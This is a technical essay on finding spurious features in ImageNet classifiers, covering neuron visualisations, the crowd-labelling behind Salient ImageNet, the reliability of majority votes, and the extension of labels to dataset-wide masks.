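A budget of 500 is effectively no limit. A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 values, so if each lies between 0 and 1, the largest possible distance between two images, from all black to all white, is √150,528, or about 388. Only the number and size of the steps and the range of pixel values limit these attacks.

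With so much freedom, gradient ascent exaggerates the pattern. The activation is an average over 49 cells, so adding the pattern to any part of the image raises it, even where the photograph had nothing like it. The activation can also rise far above anything a real photograph produces, which Neuhaus and colleagues call "overactivation". Some exaggeration is useful because it makes the pattern easier to name, but the attack doesn't show how much of the pattern an ordinary photograph needs for the neuron to respond.

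Another weakness of feature attacks is that they start from a photograph. If it shows a hummingbird at a feeder, the altered copy will probably still show both, and the labeller can find it difficult to judge which changed more. Neuhaus and colleagues found that the attacks of Singla and Feizi often resembled the photographs they started from and so added little.

### Starting from grey

Neuhaus and colleagues start from an image g in which every value is 0.5, and raise the contribution α of component l to the score of class k:

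$$z_l^{(k)} = g + \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le 30} \alpha_l^{(k)}(g+\delta)$$

A grey image contains neither a bird nor a feeder, so anything that appears in the result comes from the optimisation. A feature attack, by contrast, may only strengthen a feeder that was already in the photograph. If the generated image shows a feeder without a bird and the model classifies it as "hummingbird" with high confidence, the feeder may be a harmful feature. Neuhaus and colleagues say that the photographs are in principle enough to identify a spurious component, and that the generated image is most useful for judging how harmful the component is.

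The limit of 30 is ten times the radius usually used in adversarial training, but it still restricts how much the image can change. A change of this size, spread evenly, moves each value by about 0.08, or 20 of the 255 brightness levels. If concentrated, it could turn about 1,200 pixels, or 2.4% of the image, fully black or white. The optimisation therefore has to favour the changes that raise α most.

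This method produced an image with prominent leaves for the class "koala", one with twigs for "indigo bunting" and one with a forest for "mountain bike". Singla and Feizi's method had found no spurious feature for any of these classes. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the grey start, because the two teams also used different robust models, and one team visualised components while the other visualised neurons.

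An image generated from a grey starting image can still be ambiguous. Neuhaus and colleagues interpret the image for the hummingbird's second component as a feeder, but they also say that it shows features of red flowers. If a component responds to two different things, a single image might show only one of them, or a mixture that resembles neither.

### What none of the views shows

All these views work best for patterns in a particular part of the image. Singla and Feizi warn that their approach may miss signals without a location, such as gender and race. A heatmap could be red on a face without showing whether the neuron responds to its shape, skin colour or apparent gender. The same problem probably applies to lighting, blur and overall tint, which affect every cell of the grid.

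Comparing the images that activate a neuron most and least can help show what it responds to, as it did for Wang and colleagues with skin and hair colour in CelebA. The usual set of views leaves out the least activating images, although they take no extra work to produce.

Neurons that respond to more than one thing are also a problem. Singla and colleagues asked 14 machine learning practitioners at Microsoft to each interpret features in two groups of images. Ten could describe the features in both groups, and four in only one. In some of the failures, the feature combined two or more concepts, such as sky and wires. In others, the participants could not see how the feature's appearance related to its activation and wanted more than five examples.

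Taking the photographs from one class reduces the problem of neurons that respond to several patterns, but partly by hiding some of those patterns. One practitioner noticed that the model used the same feature for zebra patterns and for spatulas. Someone who saw only the zebras would call it a stripe detector. This is acceptable for an audit that labels class-feature pairs, since each label only has to describe what the neuron responds to within the class. But the label may not describe what the neuron responds to in other classes, and people may still miss a second pattern within the class if it doesn't appear in the top five images.

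People can interpret these pictures very differently when describing them in their own words. Crowd workers found one neuron for the class "great white shark" difficult, and their descriptions of it included "high contrast lines", "Psychedelic colors" and "triangle". They found a neuron for "scuba diver" easy, yet their descriptions of it included "tube or human", "glowing faces" and "monkey-like". A worker's confidence is therefore weak evidence that others see the same pattern. Deciding whether something is part of the object is easier than naming it, so the labels could be more consistent than the descriptions.

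### Whether people learn more from photographs or synthetic images

Feature attacks and grey-start images are kinds of feature visualisation, images that researchers optimise to activate part of a network. Several experiments have measured how much people learn from feature visualisations. Most used standard networks and images optimised from random noise, so they don't directly test the views used in the audit.

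In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed participants reference images for one unit of Inception V1, a standard image classifier. The references were either synthetic images or the photographs that activated the unit most. Participants then chose which of two new photographs also activated it strongly. They were right 92% of the time with photographs and 82% with synthetic images (guessing would give 50%). They also answered faster with photographs, and experts did no better than lay participants. With a single reference image instead of nine, accuracy fell to 73% with photographs and 65% with synthetic images.

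An audit requires people to know which part of a photograph the neuron responds to, but this task does not. A participant who mistook a feather neuron for a bird neuron would usually still choose the right photograph. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, came closer to what an audit needs. They made two copies of a photograph, covered a square in a different place on each, and asked participants which copy activated the unit more strongly.

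Participants were right about 67% of the time with synthetic references and 60% with none. Photographs, and a mixture of photographs and synthetic images, did about as well as synthetic images alone. Photographs with everything blurred except the most important patch, which resembles what a heatmap does, gave no clear advantage either. The simple rule of choosing the copy that hid less of the main object was right 63% of the time. These results suggest that people learn much less about causes from such pictures than the pictures seem to show. However, this experiment also used only Inception V1, whose units may be harder to read than those of a robust model.

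The 2023 experiment by Zimmermann and colleagues tested nine networks, including a robust ResNet-50. It used the same task as Borowski and colleagues and collected more than 130,000 responses on 767 units. Synthetic images helped people significantly more with the robust ResNet-50 than with the standard one, and more than with any other network except GoogLeNet (another name for Inception V1). This supports the claim that adversarial training makes such images easier to read. But photographs helped far more than synthetic images for every network where the researchers tested both, including the robust one.

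These scores come from the easiest version of the task, in which participants chose between two photographs from the extremes of the unit's activation. When Zimmermann and colleagues drew the photographs from the 99th percentile instead, accuracy dropped sharply with photographs as references and fell close to chance with synthetic images. They ran the harder versions only on a standard ResNet-50 and a CLIP-trained one, so it is unknown whether accuracy would drop less for a robust model. They also tested units from layers throughout each network, while an audit uses only the penultimate layer.

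Even the high scores may overstate what people understand. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) notes that participants in this kind of task also see images that barely activate the unit. In one trial, those images made it obvious that the unit did not detect corn, so a participant could rule out the corn photograph without knowing what the unit did detect. As a control, the paper replaces the strongly activating references with nearly uninformative images. If the task measured only understanding of the feature, accuracy should then fall to 50%. Borowski and colleagues found that showing both strongly and weakly activating images tended to improve accuracy, and some of that improvement could come from ruling out answers this way.

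Synthetic images sometimes reveal what a neuron responds to when photographs do not. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) visualises features inside diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. The dataset examples for one feature had no visible concept in common, but the optimised images consistently showed diagonal compositions. This is the paper's most striking case, so it does not show how often this happens, but it suggests keeping a synthetic view for neurons whose photographs have nothing obvious in common.

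### Whether synthetic images reflect how a network treats photographs

A visualisation can be easy to read and still misrepresent the network. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann et al., 2023) showed this by adding a small circuit to Inception V1 that detects whether the input is a photograph or a synthetic image. A unit with this circuit still responds to its original feature, such as feathers, in photographs, but responds to something else, such as a donut, in synthetic images. Its visualisation is a synthetic image, so it shows a donut. Giving every unit in the last layer such a circuit lowered ImageNet accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

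Another of their manipulations exploits overactivation. In a ResNet-50, they added units that activate only when the original unit's response exceeds the level that photographs produce. Optimisation pushes the response above that level, so the added units determine what the visualisation looks like. All 512 units of one layer then had nearly identical visualisations, and the network's accuracy did not change. This is a good reason to prefer a small budget, although a small budget does not guarantee that the activation stays within the natural range.

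Using a separate reference model gives an audit some protection from deliberate manipulation. Tampering with the visualisations requires access to the network being inspected, and the auditor chooses that network. A company could not hide a spurious feature by altering how its own classifier's neurons look when visualised, because the auditor visualises the reference model's neurons instead.

Unmanipulated networks can have a similar problem. Geirhos and colleagues compared the activations that photographs and visualisations of the same class produce in each layer of Inception V1. In the first two thirds of the layers, a visualisation's activations were about as different from those of photographs of the same class as the activations of photographs from other classes were. The similarity rose only in the last third. They did not test a robust model. A feature attack that starts from a photograph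 might do better because it keeps some of the photograph's content, but this needs testing.

They also proved that knowing which images give a unit its highest and lowest activation is not enough to predict its response to other images, even for quite restricted kinds of function. One partial exception is relevant to robust models. Suppose that a unit's activation f can change by at most L per unit of distance between images. Every image closer to the maximising image than

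$$\frac{f_{\max}-f_{\min}}{2L}$$

must then have an activation nearer to the maximum than to the minimum. The smaller L is relative to the unit's range of activation, the more images this covers. Adversarial training makes a network less sensitive to small changes around its training images, which is a step in this direction. But it does not guarantee a small L everywhere, and ordinary photographs are usually far from any synthetic image, so the exception gives little assurance in practice.

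Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualisations for exploration rather than confirmation, and always alongside other evidence such as dataset images. Audits with robust models mostly follow this advice, because labellers also see photographs and heatmaps. The grey-start method relies more on synthetic images, because it uses the model's confidence in them to choose which components people see. A feature found this way needs testing on real photographs before anyone calls it harmful.

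### Visualising standard models with diffusion models

The main reason for using a robust model is that gradient ascent on a standard one produces noise. *DiG-IN* (2023) avoids this noise by steering a diffusion model, which keeps the images realistic, towards images that raise the activation of a chosen neuron. The method works for any differentiable image classifier, so an auditor can inspect the model under audit directly, without assuming that a robust model shares its features.

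Steering a diffusion model with a standard classifier is difficult because the model produces many noisy intermediate images, and the classifier was not trained on such images. *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers* (2025) proposes ways to stabilise the classifier's gradients during steering. Its analysis used small networks and 64 by 64 pixel images of faces. In this paper, "robust" describes a classifier trained on the diffusion model's noisy images, not on adversarial ones.

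A diffusion generator has learned associations of its own, which is a drawback when looking for spurious features. If most of the feeders in its training images had hummingbirds beside them, it might add a bird to an image even though the neuron needs only the feeder to respond. The labeller could then mistake a spurious feature for a core one. Visualising a robust model's neuron by starting from a grey image involves no separate generator that could add the bird. Inspecting the audited model directly also gives up the protection against tampering, although realistic images would probably be harder for a hidden circuit to distinguish from photographs.

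## Having people label each feature as core or spurious

Photographs, heatmaps and feature attacks show which pattern a neuron responds to, but a person still has to judge whether the pattern is part of the object. Crowd workers made most of the published judgements when they labelled the 5,000 class-feature pairs of Salient ImageNet.

### The Salient ImageNet task

Singla and Feizi hired workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. Each task covered one class-feature pair and had two panels. The left panel showed the neuron's five most activating photographs, each with a heatmap and a feature attack. The right panel described the class with its names, a broader category, a definition, Wikipedia links and three photographs from the validation set.

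Five workers reviewed each pair. Each had to say whether the pattern belonged to the main object, a separate object or the background, give a reason, and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. The pair counted as core if at least three workers chose "main object", and as spurious otherwise. The confidence ratings did not affect the label.

Workers were told to use the heatmaps, and to turn to the feature attacks when the heatmaps were unclear. The task described the heatmaps as showing "highlighted" visual attributes and the feature attacks as showing "amplified" ones. In their written reasons, workers used "highlighted" more than 1,200 times and "amplified" only 29 times, so the labels depend mostly on where people saw red in a coarse heatmap.

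Singla and Feizi started with the 232 classes on which a standard and a robust ResNet-50 were most or least accurate, leaving out classes with middling accuracy. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) repeated the procedure for the other 768 classes. The combined totals match those in *Spuriosity Rankings*.

| | First 232 classes | All 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|
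| Pairs labelled | 1,160 | 5,000 |
| Pairs labelled spurious | 160 (13.8%) | 630 (12.6%) |
| Classes with at least one spurious feature | 93 (40%) | 357 (36%) |
| Classes with all five features spurious | 3 | 15 |

In the 768 later classes, workers labelled 468 of 3,840 pairs as spurious, or 12.2%. Starting with the easiest and hardest classes therefore made little difference to the rate. (The two parts add up to 628 spurious pairs, two fewer than the published total.)

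At $0.10 per answer, the 19,200 answers for the later pairs (3,840 pairs × 5 answers) cost $1,920, not counting any platform fees. That number of answers matches the reported 137 workers with an average of 140.15 tasks each. In the first study, the reported 205 workers with an average of 5.66 tasks each would have given only 1,160 answers, or one per pair instead of five. The average was probably calculated from the number of pairs, in which case each worker gave about 28 answers.

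Workers earned about $8 an hour in both studies, so an answer took about 45 seconds on average. The 3,840 later pairs took roughly 240 hours of work.

### What the workers disagreed about

The project's website shows the workers' individual answers for class-feature pairs. For the Alpine ibex, a mountain goat, workers judged Salient ImageNet's *feature 389* spurious by three votes to two.

| Answer | Confidence | Reason, in short |
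|---|---|---|
| Main object | 4 | The focus is on the ibex's leg and head |
| Background | 3 | The focus is on the background, not the ibex |
| Background | 5 | The focus is on the mountain behind the ibex |
| Main object | 3 | The red area is on the ibex |
| Separate object | 5 | The focus is on a mountain, which is not part of the ibex |

The workers disagreed about what the heatmaps covered, not about whether a mountain is part of an ibex. "Main object" got two votes and no other answer got more, so the feature is labeled spurious only if "background" and "separate object" are counted together. Combining them is reasonable because the mountain is not part of the animal in either case.

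Singla and colleagues' *Core Risk Minimization* paper opens with the example of a feature that is probably a mountain. It is spurious for the Alpine ibex, "ski" and "marmot", but core for three other classes, including "volcano". If this is the same neuron, one different vote would have made it core for the ibex.

Heatmaps were also hard to interpret when the object and its surroundings overlapped. Workers judged Salient ImageNet's *feature 425* to be spurious for sunglasses, again by three votes to two. The sunglasses in the photographs were being worn, and the workers disagreed about whether the red areas marked the glasses or the face. The heatmaps are too coarse to separate the two reliably. For the Walker hound, a hunting dog, three workers chose the main object and two chose the background or another object. Two of the three who chose the main object mentioned the dog's legs.

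In the vote on the trash can, three workers judged Salient ImageNet's *feature 124* to be core, while the other two said that it focused on the labels on the can, which they called a separate object. A sharper heatmap would not have settled this disagreement, because whether a label is part of the can is a matter of convention, and the instructions would have to state one.

Even unanimous votes can be doubtful. All five workers said that Salient ImageNet's *feature 118* focused on the background of can openers, but one of them noticed that a photograph showed a watch instead. This can happen because the task uses photographs that the robust model assigns to the class, including ones it gets wrong. Workers can't tell from a photograph without a can opener whether the pattern is part of one.

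Singla and Feizi accepted only workers with an approval rate of at least 95% and at least 1,000 completed tasks, and they rejected short or generic reasons. Some weak reasons still got through. One of the five workers who chose "main object" for Salient ImageNet's *feature 736*, on peacocks, only repeated what the instructions said about the red and yellow areas. The same sentence appears for the Walker hound and for Salient ImageNet's *feature 110*, on crayfish, with only the choice of object changed. The votes may still be right, but the written reasons offer little protection against careless answers.

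The vote on the crayfish was unanimous. Salient ImageNet also lists unanimous votes on *feature 1990* for shoe shops, where confidence ranged from 2 to 5, and on a cassette player feature. Of these nine pairs, five had unanimous votes and four split three to two. The pairs are not a random sample, so the proportion of close votes in the whole dataset could be quite different.

### How far to trust a majority vote

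A made-up example shows how many labels could be wrong. Suppose that each worker is right 80% of the time and that their errors are independent. The probability that at least three of five are right is

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,0.8^{k}\,0.2^{5-k} \approx 0.942$$

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 pairs are truly spurious. The majority labels about 94 of these correctly, but it also mislabels 5.8% of the 900 core pairs, or about 52, as spurious. Only 64% of the 146 pairs labelled spurious really are. The core labels are much more reliable, with about 6 errors in 854.

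Under the same assumptions, the chance that a pair labelled spurious is truly spurious depends heavily on the size of the majority, as shown below.

| Votes for spurious | Chance that the pair is truly spurious |
|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 31% |
| 4 of 5 | 88% |
| 5 of 5 | 99% |

A vote of three to two is therefore weak evidence for "spurious", and an audit should treat such pairs as undecided. Asking five new workers about each of the 630 pairs labelled spurious would cost only $315. In the example, keeping only the pairs that both groups call spurious would raise the share of spurious labels that are correct from 64% to 97%, but lose about 6% of the truly spurious pairs that the first vote found.

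The result depends heavily on how accurate the workers are, which is unknown. If each is right 90% of the time, 93% of the spurious labels are correct after a single vote. In the 80% example, workers label 14.6% of pairs as spurious. This is close to the published rate of 12.6%, so the published totals don't rule out an error rate this high.

Independence is the more doubtful assumption, because all five workers see the same heatmaps and can misread them in the same way. Suppose that workers are always right on 60% of pairs and guess on the rest. Each worker is then right 80% of the time on average, and the majority vote is no more accurate. The real labels can't be quite this bad, since such workers would label at least 20% of pairs as spurious, which is more than the real workers did. But some features are clearly harder than others, so five votes probably help less than the first calculation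 suggests.

Workers can also agree on a wrong answer. Five people can agree that a heatmap covers an animal's body when the neuron actually responds to the grass around it. To measure accuracy, researchers need some questions with known answers. *A Comprehensive Study* (Moayeri, 2022) describes this kind of quality control for RIVAL10, an image dataset with ten broad classes. Workers took a qualification exam and later were given attention checks at random points, which gave precision and recall scores for each worker. An approval rate only shows how often earlier employers accepted a worker's answers on other tasks.

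An analysis in *Core Risk Minimization* suggests that the labels are informative overall. For each class, Singla and colleagues compared images that the robust model wrongly assigned to the class with images that it assigned correctly. If the labels are right, the wrongly assigned images should activate the core features less, because the object is missing, and may activate the spurious features more. Both differences appeared in 84 classes, and both were reversed in 17. With random labels, the two counts should have been roughly equal. The result doesn't show how many individual labels are wrong, and it leaves out the classes in which both kinds of feature changed in the same direction.

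### Whether workers understood the pictures

In Barlow's crowd study, workers described features rather than classifying them as core or spurious. Under each of Barlow's two groupings, by label and by prediction, Singla and colleagues took the 20 classes with the highest error rates, 20 from the middle and the 20 with the lowest. For each class they chose the ten features most informative about errors, which gave 1,200 visualisations. They collected 5,971 answers from 312 workers at $0.50 each.

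Workers described each feature once in at most three words and once in at most 15. They also rated how easy the feature was to understand and how confident they were, and said which view was most useful. For more than 800 of the 1,200 features, the average ratings for ease and confidence were both above 3 out of 5.

| Most useful view | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Heatmap | 43.18% |
| Feature attack | 17.67% |
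| Both | 32.14% |
| Neither | 7% |

Heatmaps were the clear favourite, which fits the reasons that workers gave in the Salient ImageNet study. But about half of the answers named the feature attack, alone or together with the heatmap, so many people found it useful. These answers add up to 100%, so workers apparently couldn't choose the photographs alone. That option would have been worth offering, because photographs helped people more than synthetic images did in the experiments of Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues. The question also measured preference, and people may prefer a view that misleads them.

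Singla and colleagues measured agreement between the descriptions using word vectors, which are lists of numbers that place words with similar meanings close together. They averaged the vectors of the words in each description, leaving out common words such as "the", and then compared the descriptions in pairs:

$$A = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{a<b}\frac{u_a \cdot u_b}{\|u_a\|\,\|u_b\|}$$

Here u_a is the average vector of worker a's description and n is the number of workers. Each term is the cosine similarity of two descriptions, which is 1 if their vectors point in the same direction. Descriptions that use different words, such as "digit" and "number", can therefore count as similar.

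Agreement tended to be higher, at about 0.45 or more, when the images contained few objects and these stood out. It was also higher for longer descriptions, though this may partly come from the method, because averaging more words makes any two descriptions look more alike.

The appendix lists five features that workers found easy to describe and five that they found difficult. For the longer descriptions, average agreement was 0.419 for the easy features and 0.418 for the difficult ones. Ten examples are too few for a firm conclusion, but they don't suggest that people agree more about features they find easy. An audit therefore shouldn't use workers' ratings of ease to decide which labels to trust.

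The Microsoft practitioners who tested Barlow had to say whether features were spurious. One thought a feature for the class "seat belt" looked like a hair detector and should not be used for that class. Another suspected that the model recognised water jugs only in professional photographs or on clean backgrounds. A third pointed to a feature for a dog's face and said the model should also look at the legs and hair. The face feature is core, and the Salient ImageNet task offers no way to record that the model should use other features as well.

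### Showing photographs from two classes

The ibex vote might have been clearer if the workers had also seen photographs of volcanoes. Wong and colleagues had already used a similar design. They showed three highly activating photographs from each of two classes that use the same neuron, because photographs from a single class usually have several things in common. A mountain neuron might then be shown with three photographs of ibexes and three of volcanoes, and all six would contain a mountain.

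Annotators said whether the six photographs shared a pattern, described it, and rated their confidence. They also decided for each class whether the pattern was part of the object or its surroundings. Wong and colleagues collected answers from five annotators, weighted the votes by confidence, and kept only tasks with at least three usable answers.

The study covered 1,000 pairs of classes for the dense head and 1,000 for the sparse one. At $0.07 per answer, a task with five annotators cost $0.35 and could give two class-feature labels. That is about $0.18 per label, compared with $0.50 in Salient ImageNet.

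Singla and Feizi objected that the annotators saw no highlighted regions, and that photographs from different classes can still share several things, such as a blue sky behind both ibexes and volcanoes. But a study could easily combine the two designs by showing heatmaps for photographs from both classes. The main limitation is that the neuron must have a substantial weight for at least two classes. The neuron may also respond to different things in each class, and annotators would then find no common pattern even if the feature was clear within one class.

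Weighting votes by confidence would not have changed the outcome in any of the four close cases described above. For the ibex, the confidence ratings add up to 13 for spurious and 7 for core.

### One expert with stricter criteria

Neuhaus and colleagues used a single machine learning researcher instead of a crowd. For each class, the researcher looked at ten neural PCA components, each with an image generated from grey, five training photographs and heatmaps for all of them. A component counted as spurious only if it met all three of these conditions:

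1. The generated image mainly showed an object that does not belong to the class.
2. The five training photographs consistently showed this object.
3. The heatmaps were mostly outside the class object.

The Salient ImageNet question is closest to the third condition. The first condition is much stricter, because it excludes any component whose generated image mainly shows the class object. This strictness suits Neuhaus and colleagues, who wanted only harmful features. They criticise the earlier work for leaving it unclear whether its spurious features are harmful. That is a fair objection to how people might use the crowd labels, but the workers only had to say whether a pattern was part of the object.

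The expert took about 45 seconds to label each class, or 13 hours for all 1,000 classes. That is 4.5 seconds per component, whereas five crowd workers labelled each pair and each took about ten times as long. The crowd workers were slower partly because they had to give written reasons. The expert had also practised on thousands of similar pictures by the end, while a worker in the first Salient ImageNet study had seen only a few dozen.

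The researcher marked 337 components as spurious. A second person checked these and removed 15, leaving 322. This check removes false positives, which are the main problem when few features are truly spurious, and it required looking at only about 3% of the 10,000 components. However, it could not catch spurious components that the researcher had missed. The second person also knew the researcher's decisions, so their agreement on 96% of the 337 components probably overstates how often two independent experts would agree.

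Expertise itself may not have made these labels better. In Borowski and colleagues' experiment, experts did no better than lay participants, although the task was to predict activations rather than label features. The strict criteria and the second check are more likely to have helped, and a crowd study could use both.

The two sets of labels are hard to compare directly. For some classes, such as tench (a freshwater fish), Neuhaus and colleagues found a spurious feature and Salient ImageNet has none. The workers may have mislabelled the feature, or the top five neurons may not have shown it. To tell which happened, researchers would have to give both groups of labellers the same neurons and pictures.

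### Replacing people with object outlines

Since the crowd workers mostly judged where the heatmap lay, a program could make much the same judgement from an outline of the object. Let m(p) be the value of the activation map at pixel p, and let s(p) be 1 inside the outline and 0 outside it. The share of the map that falls on the object is

$$o = \frac{\sum_p m(p)\,s(p)}{\sum_p m(p)}$$

If 80% of a heatmap lay on the mountain and 20% on the ibex, o would be 0.2. The program would average o over several photographs and label the feature as spurious if the average was low. This could settle disagreements like the one about the ibex, where people described the same heatmap differently.

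Drawing the outlines by hand need not cost more than voting. Moayeri paid $0.10 per outline for RIVAL10. At that rate, outlining five photographs for each of five neurons costs $2.50 per class, the same as five votes on each of five pairs. It would often cost less, because neurons may share photographs and a shared photograph needs only one outline. A segmentation model, which draws outlines automatically, would reduce the cost further.

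The method would have the same weaknesses as the heatmaps. In an example from the *Core Risk Minimization* paper, the map of a spurious feature focuses on the background but also covers much of the object, so the result would depend on the chosen threshold. Sunglasses would still be hard to separate from the face behind them, and the labels on a trash can would always count as core because they lie inside its outline. A class such as "lakeshore" has no clear outline. The program also wouldn't name the pattern, and researchers need a name to collect new photographs that contain it.

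### Replacing people with vision-language models

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and outputs text, so it could be given the same two panels and question as the workers. It could also name the pattern and explain its choice. Unlike an outline, it could apply a written rule about borderline cases, such as labels on a trash can.

Simple agreement with the crowd would be a poor test of such a model. Of the 5,000 pairs, 4,370 are labelled core, so a program that always answers "core" agrees with the crowd 87.4% of the time without finding any spurious features. Even a model that agreed 90% of the time could miss many of them. If it labelled 630 pairs as spurious, the same number as the crowd, it would find only 380 of the crowd's spurious pairs. Researchers should therefore report how many of the crowd's spurious pairs a model finds, and how many of the pairs it labels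 spurious match the crowd's label.

They would also need better labels to compare it with. In the example with workers who are right 80% of the time, a perfect labeller would agree with the crowd on only 94% of pairs, and would appear wrong on more than a third of the pairs the crowd called spurious. A smaller set of pairs, each examined by several careful people, would be a better test than all 5,000 crowd labels. It should include many spurious and borderline pairs, because a random sample would be mostly easy core ones.

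A vision-language model might also have learned the same associations as the classifier under audit, and so report a hummingbird in a photograph that shows only a feeder. *Core Risk Minimization* tested 42 models, and the versions of CLIP built on transformers depended least on the core regions of images relative to the other regions. Many vision-language models use a CLIP network to process images. Classifying a photograph is a different task from answering a question about a heatmap, so this result doesn't show that vision-language models would label features wrongly. But it is a reason to have people check some of the features that the model labels core, as well as those it labels spurious.

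## Extending a label from five images to the whole dataset

A core or spurious label is based on five photographs, but auditors need to know where the pattern appears in hundreds of images per class. Asking people about each image would cost too much. At the labelling study's prices, five votes on each of the 260 most activating images for all 5,000 class-feature pairs would cost $650,000 instead of $2,500.

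Singla and Feizi use the neuron as a detector. For each pair of class and neuron, they sort the class's training images by the neuron's activation and keep the top k. These images all get the label that workers gave the pair. The neuron's activation map, with values from 0 to 1, serves as a soft mask that shows where the pattern is in each image.

The images the workers saw differ slightly from the images that receive masks. The workers saw photographs that the robust model assigned to the class, while the masks go to photographs that ImageNet labels as that class. A photograph that the workers used to decide on a label may therefore not receive that label itself.

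Singla and colleagues argue in *Core Risk Minimization* that the extension should work because a model associates a pattern with a class only if enough of the class's images contain it. But that number can be smaller than k. For example, fewer than 200 hummingbird images show a whole feeder, so even a perfect feeder detector's top 260 images would include some that show something else, such as parts of feeders.

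### Whether the maps stay on the same pattern

Two crowd studies tested whether a feature's activation maps still mark the same pattern in images that activate it less. Singla and Feizi took the 65 images that most activated each of their 160 spurious features. Workers saw the five images with the highest activation and the five with the lowest from each set, along with their heatmaps. They said whether the heatmaps highlighted the same pattern in both groups, highlighted different patterns, or were unclear. A feature passed if most of its five workers answered "same".

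For the larger study, Singla and colleagues took the top 260 images for each of the 5,000 pairs. They picked the five images with the lowest activations and ten of the others at random, and showed workers the 15 in three panels sorted by activation. The workers marked any heatmap that looked different from at least three others in its panel, then judged whether the heatmaps in the three panels highlighted the same pattern.

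| | Top 65 images | Top 260 images |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the class's training images | 5% | 20% |
| Heatmaps shown per pair | 10 | 15 |
| Spurious pairs that passed | 152 of 160 (95%) | 547 of 630 (86.83%) |
| Core pairs that passed | Not tested | 4,216 of 4,370 (96.48%) |
| All pairs that passed | – | 4,763 of 5,000 (95.26%) |

For spurious features, the success rate was 95% in the top-65 study and 86.83% in the larger study of 260 images. The larger study's overall rate of 95.26% isn't comparable to the 95%, because the top-65 study covered only spurious features. Spurious pairs were 12.6% of all pairs in the larger study but 35% of the failures.

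The most likely reason is that spurious cues appear in too few images. Fur appears in nearly every photograph of an otter, but a cue found in 10% of a class appears in only about 130 images, so at least half of the top 260 lack it. The maps for those images mark whatever else activates the neuron, and because of the rescaling they look just as definite as the others. The stricter design of the larger study may also explain part of the drop.

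As a remedy, Singla and Feizi suggest trying different values of k for a pair until the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked images in the set show the same pattern. This would suit rare cues, but both studies used a fixed k.

The published accounts differ on how many of the five workers had to agree in the top-260 study. The main text of *Core Risk Minimization* gives a majority, which would be three. Its appendix gives at least four, as does the appendix of *Spuriosity Rankings*, where Wang and colleagues report the same study. Four is probably right, since the appendices describe the procedure in more detail. However, their wording is nearly identical, so they are not independent evidence.

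The threshold affects how impressive the result is. Suppose workers answer independently and all pairs are equally clear. For 95% of pairs to pass, each worker would have to see a match about 93% of the time with a threshold of four, but only 81% of the time with a threshold of three.

Neither study tested whether "core" or "spurious" was the right label, because workers only compared heatmaps with one another. If the original labellers mistook grass for part of an animal and the heatmaps highlight the grass in all 260 images, the pair still passes and the dataset gains 260 wrong core masks. Passing also doesn't show which side was right when the labellers split three to two, as they did over the mountain behind the Alpine ibex.

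The top-260 study is also only weakly linked to the photographs the labellers saw. Ten images drawn at random from 255 have only about an 18% chance of including any of the five most activating. Most workers therefore checked that the maps agreed with each other without seeing the images that best show what the neuron responds to. The top-65 study did include those images.

### The two datasets

Salient ImageNet, the dataset that Singla and Feizi built this way, contains 52,521 images from 232 classes. Each image comes with its class label and its core and spurious masks. Keeping 65 images for each of the 1,160 class-neuron pairs gives 75,400 masks, so many of the images have more than one.

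Salient ImageNet-1M covers all 1,000 classes. Its test set holds the top 65 images for every pair, 226,946 in total, and its training set holds the other 1,054,221 images in the ImageNet training set. Most ImageNet classifiers have therefore already trained on the "test" images.

Published counts of the masks vary widely because they include different images:

| Which masks | Number |
|---|---|
| Top 65 images for all 5,000 pairs | 325,000 |
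| Top 260 images for the 4,216 core pairs that passed | 1,096,160 |
| All five masks for every image | 6,405,835 |

The "1M" in the name refers to the 1,096,160 core masks, a count given on the University of Maryland's *Salient Imagenet Dataset* page. These masks cover 565,950 different images. Only about 19% of the masks belong to the top 260 of a pair that passed, and workers looked at 15 from each such set. Singla and colleagues warn that masks beyond the top 260 may be worse, and note that users can keep only the top k. Dropping the 83 spurious pairs that failed would also make the set of spurious masks more reliable.

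The dataset has no core masks for the 15 classes in which workers judged all five features spurious. *Hard ImageNet* (Moayeri, Singla and Feizi, 2022) filled this gap with hand-drawn outlines for 19,097 training images and 750 validation images. The classes include "ski", "snorkel", "howler monkey" and "space bar". Their objects are much smaller and less centred than those in RIVAL10, the dataset of ten broad classes. The standard preparation of ImageNet images keeps only a central square, which sometimes removes the object entirely and leaves a classifier with only the context.

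### Patterns that several classes share

Labels for all 1,000 classes show how one pattern's role changes from class to class. The mountain feature is spurious for the Alpine ibex and two other classes but core for "mountain", "valley" and "volcano". Neuron 925, which probably responds to water, is spurious for at least five classes: black swan, red-breasted merganser, American coot, drake and hippopotamus. The 630 spurious pairs therefore involve fewer than 630 different patterns.

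Two classes can also share a pattern that makes them easier to confuse. Singla and Feizi found that tree branches link the titi, a monkey, with the junco, a small bird, and that food links "plate" with "ice cream".

Wang and colleagues report that 63.8% of the spurious features are core for some other class. A car's metallic body, for example, is spurious for "car wheel" but core for the classes of cars. The network needs such a pattern, so the problem is the pattern's link to the class for which it is spurious. Deleting the neuron would make the network worse at recognizing the classes for which the pattern is core.

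The share could be too low because the count covers only the top five neurons per class, and a neuron that ranks sixth may detect part of the object without having been labelled. Labelling errors probably push the share up. If workers wrongly called a fur neuron spurious for one breed of dog, the same neuron would probably be core for another breed, and the mistake would count as a shared feature. Recomputing the share with only the unanimous labels would show how much these errors change it.

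### Scoring an image for spuriosity

The activations can also be used without the maps, to sort the images of a class by how strongly they show its spurious features. Wang and colleagues call this quantity spuriosity. For an image x and a class c, they compute

$$\text{spuriosity}_c(x) = \frac{1}{|S(c)|}\sum_{j \in S(c)} \frac{\phi_j(x)-\mu_{jc}}{\sigma_{jc}}$$

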